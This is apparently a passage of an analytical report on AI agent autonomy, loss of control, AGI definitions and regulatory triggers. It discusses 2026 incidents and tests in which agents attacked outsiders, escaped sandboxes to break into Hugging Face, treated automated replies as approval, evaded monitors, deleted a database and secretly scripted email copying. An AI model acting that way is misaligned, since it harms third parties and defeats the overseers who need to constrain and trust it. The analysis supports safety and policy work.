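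An explicit prohibition may change a model's behavior more than facts about its situation. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 indications to Mythos 5's notes that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A rule in the user's own message might work better than one in the agent's notes, but a 12% failure rate is too high to justify leaving out a technical barrier.

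Astra's behaviour also depended on whether a person was there to answer it. In the ten worst scenarios, it asked for permission to take a particular action in 82% of runs, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. It always received the same automated reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In 44% of runs it treated that reply as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. Asking first gives a user the chance to refuse, so it offers little protection when nobody is there. On the five-level scale, the only difference between having a user present and not is that the user goes from approver to observer. AISI did not test how Astra would respond to a human who said no.

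OpenAI varied both the model and the conditions in one experiment, which is the most useful design for this question. Its agents worked in email, sales and project-management software on tasks where mistakes were easy to make. Some received a confirmation policy, which is instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval. The figures are the percentages of runs that ended badly.

| Outcome and model | Without the policy | With the policy |
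|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harm, Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| Any unintended harm, Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| Unauthorised transactions, Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half but made little difference to Astra's, which was already low. Replacing Sol with Astra helped more overall than adding the policy, but for unauthorised transactions, Sol with the policy did almost as well as Astra without it. The benefit of a safeguard therefore depends on the model, so we cannot say in general that the model matters more than the conditions.

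The policy is also a weak safeguard because it relies on the model to follow an instruction rather than on the harness to enforce a permission setting. Checks outside the model vary in quality too. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, human testers let through about eight times as many as the classifier did, even though the agent was the same.

### Personality, model and rules on Moltbook

Those experiments changed an agent's task instructions or its safeguards. Owners also write character files, and *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these files matter on a live site. The researchers ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent had the default settings, four had different personalities in their SOUL.md files, four ran on different models, and four had different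 rules about autonomy and memory.

| What the researchers changed | Average words per post or comment | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one agent) | 92 | 11 | 8 |
| Personality (four agents) | 9 to 261 | 3 to 33 | 4 to 9 |
| Model (four agents) | 96 to 216 | 14 to 20 | 1 to 6 |
| Rules and memory (four agents) | 66 to 93 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 11 |

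Agents with the wordiest personality file wrote 28 times as much per post as those with the tersest. Post length differed a little over twofold between the four models and 1.4-fold between the sets of rules. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the personality file has the strongest influence on an agent's behaviour, at least for length and style. However, the number of communities an agent joined ranged most widely among agents that differed only in their rules and memory.

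The comparison favours personality, because the researchers chose four characters that were as different as possible. The tersest agent was told to speak rarely, so its nine-word posts show that it followed its instructions. Four equally extreme sets of rules might have produced a much wider spread. Each condition also had only one agent, so nobody knows how much two identical agents would have differed by chance. The agents that ran on different models received a slightly different prompt from the default agent, which makes comparisons with it less reliable.

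The study measured style, such as an agent disagreeing in a third of its sentences, rather than harm. The "low-autonomy" agents had the same access as the others and were only told to check each action for accuracy and safety, so the experiment cannot show what happens when an owner takes away permissions. It does show that a few paragraphs of text can greatly change an agent's conduct without changing its model. That makes it more plausible that the combative character file in the matplotlib case contributed to the attack on Shambaugh.

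### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) attribute the danger mainly to deployment. They argue that risk grows as people cede more control to an agent, and that nobody should build an agent with full control. They worked at Hugging Face when they wrote the paper, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems.

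One scale ranks agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next level it chooses between paths, at the one above that it chooses which tools to use and how, and above that it decides whether to keep going. At the top level it writes and runs new code. Below the top level, developers decide what code the agent can run, so they can rule out whole kinds of harm, for example by blocking messages to outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may cause those harms in ways its developers never considered.

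Mitchell and colleagues then examine how giving agents more control affects 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They find that it increases the risk for nine of these values and brings both benefits and risks for the other five, including efficiency and fairness. An agent with access to a bank account can shop for its owner but can also empty the account. They find no clear benefit that requires full autonomy, so they recommend semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

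Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the report with other warning systems and found it was wrong. If the computers had been able to launch a response themselves, nobody would have had the chance to check the report first.

This reasoning fits the model of expected harm. If the agent stays the same, ceding control increases the number of actions and the share of harmful ones that nobody catches, and open-ended access increases the harm an action could do. But Mitchell and colleagues based their conclusions on an analysis of what companies, researchers and journalists had written about agents, and did not measure how any agent behaved. Their argument gives good reason to expect risk to rise as people cede control, but it doesn't show how steeply,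 or whether a better model could offset the increase.

They also define full autonomy in two different ways. The first definition covers any agent that creates and runs new code. It includes Claude Code even when the user approves every command, but excludes an agent that deletes email all night with a fixed set of tools. The second covers only agents that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A ban on those agents would be easier to defend but would miss some important cases, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face after getting past constraints OpenAI had placed on them.

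Feng and colleagues instead propose matching autonomy to the task. A weak agent can work alone on a simple, well-defined job, while a strong one may still have to consult its user regularly. For high-stakes work that needs expertise, they suggest keeping the user in charge throughout. They also propose that an independent body certify how autonomously an agent behaves, so that other developers know. Mitchell and colleagues could accept most of this, since they also favour different degrees of control for different purposes. The two groups disagree mainly about the highest level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues would let an agent run without human involvement in a closed environment, which is safe only to the extent that the environment is closed.

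Another reply is that keeping a human in the loop can do little to prevent harm. An owner who clicks "approve" without reading catches hardly any more harmful actions than she would with no approval step, but her company may believe that someone is checking and give the agent more access. AISI's automated reply to Astra was an extreme case, because no person was involved in the approval. Unlike a programmer facing her fiftieth permission request of the afternoon, the officers who exposed the false alarm in 1980 had other warning systems to consult and a very strong reason to consult them.

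This reply is a decisive objection to requiring a human to approve everything, but Mitchell and colleagues also ask for reliable ways to override an agent and clear boundaries on what it can do. The objection doesn't apply to those measures, because a boundary works whether or not anyone is paying attention. Their argument is most convincing as a case against giving an agent open-ended access when only the model's own judgement limits what it does.

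### What would losing control require?

People would lose control of an agent, with no clear way to regain it, only if several conditions held at once. Some of these conditions are capabilities, some are dispositions (what a model tends to do when it has the choice), and some are decisions about deployment.

| What it would take | Kind | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long technical work without help, including breaking into protected systems | Capability | Both Astra models took control of AISI's simulated network, which had no human defenders |
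| Escaping detection | Capability | Astra sometimes evaded monitors, mostly when testers told it to |
| Continuing to run after people try to stop it | Capability | None of the tests described here measured this |
| A tendency to use these abilities against people's wishes | Disposition | Several models attacked outsiders, usually to complete an assigned task |
| Access to the internet, logins and computing power | Deployment | Some testers allowed internet access on purpose and others by mistake |
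| Nobody able to notice and intervene in time | Deployment | AISI contained the July incident about an hour after discovering it |

An owner can reduce the capabilities only by choosing a weaker model. She has some influence over disposition through her instructions, but the developer has much more. The last two conditions are largely up to whoever runs the agent. For example, OpenAI notes that in AISI's July tests, internet access was intentionally on so that agents could find their own tools, and that the hacking filters were off. Different settings would probably have prevented the harm even with the same models.

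Loss of control requires all of these conditions, so preventing any one of them should be enough. This is the best argument for concentrating on deployment, where people can act today without first working out how to train a trustworthy model. But the argument assumes that whoever runs the agent wants to prevent harm. A criminal who directs an agent to break into a company will give it all the access it needs, and only the developer's safeguards or the company's defences can stop the attack.

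The argument also assumes that whoever deploys an agent controls what it can access. Keeping an agent off the internet denies it access only if it cannot find its own way out. AISI warns that sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee, Help Net Security reports. Permissions firmly limit what a weak agent can reach, but an agent that can find unknown flaws in the software enforcing them is limited only as long as that software remains secure.

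## Does concern have to wait for AGI?

Whether the incidents of 2026 came before AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Some definitions are based only on what a system can do. Others also require it to work without a person, so whether a system qualifies as AGI depends partly on the permissions people give it.

### Is autonomy part of the definition?

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine definitions of AGI and built a scale from two measures. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They consider this level the closest match to most earlier definitions. Expert AGI reaches the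 90th percentile, Exceptional AGI reaches the 99th, and superintelligence outperforms everyone. They rated the chatbots of 2023 as only "Emerging AGI", equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at most tasks.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately left deployment out of their definition of AGI. They would count a system as able to do a lawyer's job even if the law forbade using it that way. They grade autonomy on a separate scale of six levels, from no AI at all to a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, but designers and users still choose among them, so a firm could use a Competent AGI only for proofreading.

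OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Suppose a company builds a model that does most jobs better than people but requires a human to approve every action. Morris and colleagues would call it AGI. Under the charter, it arguably would not become AGI until someone changed the settings to remove the approval step. But "highly autonomous" could instead mean able to work alone, whether or not anyone allows it, which would bring the two definitions closer. The charter does not specify which meaning applies.

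On the stricter reading, a system is not AGI until it has been given freedom to act. If part of the danger comes from giving it that freedom, waiting for AGI before worrying would be a mistake, because the worry would begin only after people had taken the risky step. The charter does not recommend waiting, and it predicts that AI will have "broad societal impact before AGI".

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of AGI definitions. It rates the scale of Morris and colleagues highly for being explicit about the role of autonomy. It rates the scale lower on how people would revise it, because there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing the tests, and both remain linked to the laboratory that wrote the scale.

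Morris and colleagues also predicted that fully autonomous personal assistants would become practical only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Their highest level of autonomy assumes an agent that stays within its user's intentions without continuous oversight and consults a person when it should. Some owners have granted autonomy without waiting for such an agent. MJ Rathbun's owner told it not to ask before responding, and some of HubSpot's customers run agents that start themselves with nobody present. Morris and colleagues could reply that they were predicting when full autonomy would work well, and that an agent which attacks a volunteer programmer is not working well. But people are granting the autonomy before agents have the judgement it requires, which is a reason to worry earlier.

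### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that people may look back and conclude that AGI was created "about this time", possibly with this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

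Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared on X that AGI had arrived. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026), he added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 units of Nvidia's hardware, so the announcement also promoted Nvidia's products. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied the same day that Huang had not defined AGI or given enough evidence. Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

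Huang had given a modest definition of AGI earlier in the year. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that he considered AGI already achieved if an agent could create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an agent into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so that it has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness (the software around the model), which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests.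 Both scores were records, according to ARC Prize. At a medium reasoning setting the gap was wider, 38.6% against 98.4%. The model was the same in each comparison, so most of the gap came from the harness.

ARC Prize does not treat even the higher score as proof of AGI, because the environments are closed and follow fixed rules. The results also don't settle whether Astra meets the charter's test. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which measures whether a model can carry out a multi-step workflow, and 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work.

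Financial markets hardly reacted to Huang's declaration. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, real interest rates would rise, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Real interest rates are a sensible test of whether investors expect a boom, but a system could meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI without causing one.

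Astra can do the same things to somebody else's computer whether Huang or Marcus is right about AGI. In AISI's simulations, it attacked outside software in 29.2% of runs.

### What a median of 2050 means

The most careful recent forecast seems to put AGI decades away. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 from its panel of experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions.

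Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts' median chance that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists was 80%. Someone who held both median views would give AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), and would reach 50% only some years later.

The definition is also far more demanding than most. A system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. An agent could outperform almost every hacker in the world and still not qualify because it was only average at literary translation. The forecast therefore gives no date for the abilities that matter to a particular harm. Agents broke into Hugging Face 24 years before the experts' median date. The institute has separately said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so that date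 may also be too late.

| Definition | What the system must do | Is autonomy part of it? | Has it arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | No, they grade it separately | Nobody has an agreed test |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Yes | No formal claim |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not mentioned | Not proven by its benchmark |
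| Huang, earlier in 2026 | Create an app briefly worth a billion dollars | In effect, yes | Yes, according to him |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Not mentioned | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

Someone who resolves to start worrying when AGI arrives could therefore start in early 2026 or in the middle of the century.

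### Harms that do not need AGI

Chan, Salganik and colleagues argued early for concern about systems short of AGI in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). They identify four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination: people give it a goal without specifying how to reach it, it affects the world without a person in between, it acts as though pursuing an objective, and it plans over long periods. A system can have all four without matching people across most intellectual work.

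MJ Rathbun fits the description well because its owner gave it a broad aim, let it publish directly and left it running for days. The argument covers harm to particular people, such as Shambaugh, and harm that spreads slowly through institutions and often falls on those least able to object. Chan and colleagues add that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from the people who built or deployed it.

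In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan go further, arguing that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on, because no level of capability brings sudden effects by itself. Firms still have to find uses for a system, reorganise their work around it and decide what to let it control. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power to change things in the world, which depends heavily on what people connect it to. The deletion at Replit is a small example, since the agent's power over the database came from its access.

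Kapoor and Narayanan's argument does not support every early worry, though, since they use the same distinction to reject the idea of a point beyond which people can no longer keep control. Their rejection is more convincing for agents that stay inside their permissions than for those that broke out of OpenAI's test. Those agents used their capability to gain access that nobody had given them, so they gained power without any owner deciding to grant it.

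Assessing only individual systems can also miss danger from a group. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues suggest that general capability might first appear as "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills. A company that tests its agents one at a time might find nothing alarming and still create a dangerous combination. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting agents interact in controlled markets, with audits, reputation records and human oversight.

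The July break-in gives this idea some support. One agent found the exposed logins, another assigned jobs to hundreds of others, and together they got further than most would have alone. But nearly all the attacking agents ran on one research model, so they were closer to many copies of one hacker than to a team of specialists. The incident is therefore good evidence that coordination can make agents more dangerous, but weak evidence that a group of narrow agents can become generally intelligent.

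### Slow harms and the loss of influence

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event caused by a very advanced system. An accumulative catastrophe builds up through smaller, connected disruptions that gradually cross critical thresholds. By then society is too weak to recover, and it may never be able to identify when things went wrong.

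Benjamin Boudreaux gives a similar account in *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a discussion among five experts at the research organisation RAND. He compares AI to climate change and stresses that the harm he fears requires neither AGI nor superintelligence. His evidence is that social media, which he counts as a form of AI, has already damaged trust and institutions. His colleague Jonathan Welburn also fears serious damage, chiefly from the concentration of wealth and power, but expects it to be temporary, even if it lasts for generations. Evidence about agents cannot settle their disagreement, which is about whether societies can repair what AI damages.

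*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way AI could cause permanent damage without anyone losing control of an individual agent. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI gradually takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to do what people want, and people will have less leverage to object. Changes in one area can speed up changes in another. For example, a company that no longer depends on human workers can lobby for laws that favor the company over workers.

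This argument covers a harm that a search for rogue agents would never find, because each owner may be satisfied with what her agent does. The process can start well before AGI, but it probably can't finish without something like it. The full outcome requires AI that can replace people across most of the economy, which is close to the charter's definition of AGI. There is also little direct evidence that the process has started. Pan and colleagues found that most companies keep their agents under close control, and a firm still needs its staff if they must approve every few steps an agent takes.

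### Do the gravest outcomes need far more capability?

Morris and colleagues expect extinction and other extreme risks to emerge mostly with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence, when a system might be able to deceive the people in charge of it across a broad range of tasks. They think risks below Expert AGI come more from human actions, including accidental misuse. They also expect some problems to shrink as systems improve and make fewer mistakes.

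On this view, the incidents of 2026 are mainly warnings. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, Broad and Metz (2026) write that companies can still shut down a system that misbehaves, and that resistance to shutdown remains hypothetical. They quote Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as saying "We are very far away." He says an escaped virus worries him much more than an escaped AI.

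Etzioni's comparison works against the fear of an AI that kills millions on its own initiative. It works less well against misuse, because AI might help someone make the virus. Jeff Alstott, another member of RAND's panel, worries that people could use AI to recreate smallpox, which has so far required rare technical knowledge. A model could provide that knowledge in a chat window, with no tools or autonomy. The danger would depend on the model's capability in one field, and it would matter little whether the model counted as AGI or needed approval before acting.

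Some of the people most afraid of superintelligence also see the present incidents as warnings. Stuart Russell, who calls the July break-in a loss of control, asked an audience in November how people could keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves, the Hindustan Times reports. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and says the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The percentage is his personal judgement, and he did not show how he reached it. But if the danger is real and nobody has a solution, one has to be found before superintelligence arrives, which is a reason to act early.

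How much we can learn from the incidents depends on whether the same failures would recur in stronger systems. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent whose context had been reset wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, so nobody was harmed. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist hidden instructions, but nobody can yet tell whether that is the cause. If it is, developers may be able to correct the behaviour, as they appear to have done with some of the habits that OpenAI's tests measured in Astra. If the cause is instead something that grows with capability, stronger agents are likely to behave the same way, and could do harm.

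In September, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI offered a more practical definition of loss of control: a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to the Hindustan Times. A system can meet that definition without being smarter than the people trying to control it. OpenAI could not constrain its agents in July because it did not know what they were doing.

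### How strong is the chain?

Another objection to the extinction scenarios is that they depend on a long series of events, most of which nobody has observed. An agent would have to become capable enough, act against people's wishes, escape, acquire money or equipment, defeat attempts to stop it, and find a physical way to kill almost everyone.

In ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, Mark Molyneux of the software company Commvault points out that an agent "cannot simply decide to launch a nuclear weapon". Daryl Flack, a partner at Avella Security, warns against treating controlled demonstrations as evidence that agents are about to act at scale beyond human control. Live Science's opinion article *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* adds that AI depends on electricity, cooling, chips and technicians, any of which people could withhold.

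The length of the chain matters less than it seems. If six independent steps each have a 50% chance, all six happen about 1.6% of the time. If each has an 80% chance, all six happen about 26% of the time. Nobody has good estimates for the later steps, so people can use this arithmetic to justify either calm or alarm. The steps are also not independent, because an agent that is good at escaping is probably also good at avoiding shutdown. And a chain describes only one route, so ruling it out leaves others open. The objection is most effective against people who describe one detailed scenario and treat it as likely.

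It also doesn't address ordinary harms. An agent damaged Shambaugh's reputation in two steps, by writing the post and publishing it. Dom Selvon, of the consultancy Valliance, complains in the same ITPro article that companies give agents "real credentials and authority" and then have them read email and websites that outsiders can write to. The Live Science article concludes that the most worrying systems are incomplete intelligences acting on narrow objectives. Neither concern depends on agents overcoming the physical barriers that make extinction difficult.

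### What should set off a rule?

Few rules take effect only when AGI arrives, but one in OpenAI's charter comes close. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values nears AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Brockman, Huang and Marcus disagree about whether success has already happened, so it is hard to see how anyone could apply this. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the company's newer principles, from April, as less concerned with a future AGI and more with present problems. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments to solve serious problems before proceeding, but the passage specifies no measurement that would begin one.

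Other rules use either a model's capability or the way people deploy it.

| Rule | What sets it off | What it asks for | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level | A model can find unknown flaws and attack well-defended systems largely by itself | Safeguards during development as well as at release | Company policy |
| EU computing threshold | Training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations | Testing, risk reduction and reports of serious incidents | Law |
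| EU high-risk uses | Use for a listed purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring | Human oversight, record-keeping and risk management | Law, with the duties postponed |
| Reserve Bank of India's draft | A financial firm uses a model, which it classifies partly by autonomy and possible actions | Oversight, and the ability to override or switch off the model | Draft of 24 June |
| Singapore's framework for agents | An organisation deploys an agent | Limits on tools and access, and approval of significant actions | Voluntary |
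| Autonomy certificates | A developer submits an agent to an outside body | A public statement of how the agent behaves | Academic proposal |

A capability trigger lets a developer act before anyone has used the model. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, two days before launch, and restricted its most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users. The EU's threshold is easier to apply because a company can count calculations without running tests. But it is only a rough guide to ability, and it cannot reflect the tools an owner connects later.

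A deployment trigger can take account of those tools. The same model might need no special precautions when it summarises documents but strict ones when it decides who gets a loan. But regulators have to list the dangerous uses in advance or rely on each organisation to assess its own uses.

The certificates Feng and colleagues propose would fall between the two, because an outside body would examine an agent with a given set of capabilities in a given environment. Other developers could then decide whether to let that agent interact with their own.

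### Would any of these have applied in time?

OpenAI's Critical level would not have covered the attack on Shambaugh whenever it happened, because writing a hostile blog post takes no hacking skill. The EU's computing threshold probably applied to the companies whose models MJ Rathbun used, but it is meant for much larger risks and places no duties on the agent's owner.

OpenAI's capability triggers offered little protection against the break-in at Hugging Face, even though the agents were skilled hackers. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, received that rating more than seven weeks after the attack began, so neither model involved had it. A rating of High, the next level down, would not have helped much, because the agents attacked during an internal test. Under the version of the policy that OpenAI published in April 2025, High requires safeguards against misuse before release,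 and only Critical extends them to development.

EU law has a similar gap. Its rules for general-purpose models exclude models used only for research and development before they go on the market, so they probably did not cover the unreleased research model that ran most of the attacking agents. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, but the European Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August, three weeks after the break-in.

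*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, the declaration that the leaders of Finland and Norway announced in September, would require testing before release and bar models that fail. That might keep a dangerous model away from customers, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because the testing itself put the company in danger and OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved.

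Rules that apply when an agent is deployed fit the matplotlib incident better, at least on paper. Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Shambaugh. An owner who followed its advice would have limited what the agent could access and decided which actions needed approval. If those actions included publishing claims about a named person, the owner would have seen the post before it was published. But the framework is voluntary and addresses organisations, whereas the agent, MJ Rathbun, belonged to an anonymous individual who wanted to be asked as little as possible. The EU's high-risk rules would not have applied to that owner either. Contributing code to a charting library is not a listed use, and the duties do not begin until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's report on the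 law that postponed them.

India's draft covers only institutions that the Reserve Bank regulates, so it could not have applied to either case. Even if it had applied, its best-known requirement, a kill switch, would have changed little, because MJ Rathbun's owner and OpenAI could already stop their agents. The owner chose not to, and OpenAI did not know that it needed to, so the duty of oversight matters more than the kill switch.

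The draft's use of two criteria is more helpful. OpenAI's agents would have looked safe on autonomy alone, because the company had tried to confine each of them to a sandbox. They would have looked dangerous on the second criterion, the actions they were capable of, but only if the assessor considered what they could do after getting out. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how an agent is *designed* to operate, so an autonomy certificate might have described the July agents accurately and still given no warning of what they did. A certificate for MJ Rathbun would have gone out of date whenever the owner switched models or the agent edited its own character file.

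A trigger based on earlier misbehaviour would have fitted the break-in better than any of these. OpenAI staff had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May and recognised the agents' message board on 27 June, but let the test continue. A rule that required OpenAI to halt such tests after any unauthorised communication, and to restart only once someone outside the team had checked the repairs, would have applied at least two weeks before the attack. It would not have required a capability rating, a list of uses or a view on whether the agents were AGI.

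Such a rule would disrupt work, because agents often do small things they were not asked to do, and a company that stopped for all of them would get little done. It would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Shambaugh, which was the first serious sign of trouble from that agent. At most, it could have made the owner take the post down and suspend the agent on the first day instead of leaving it running for six days.
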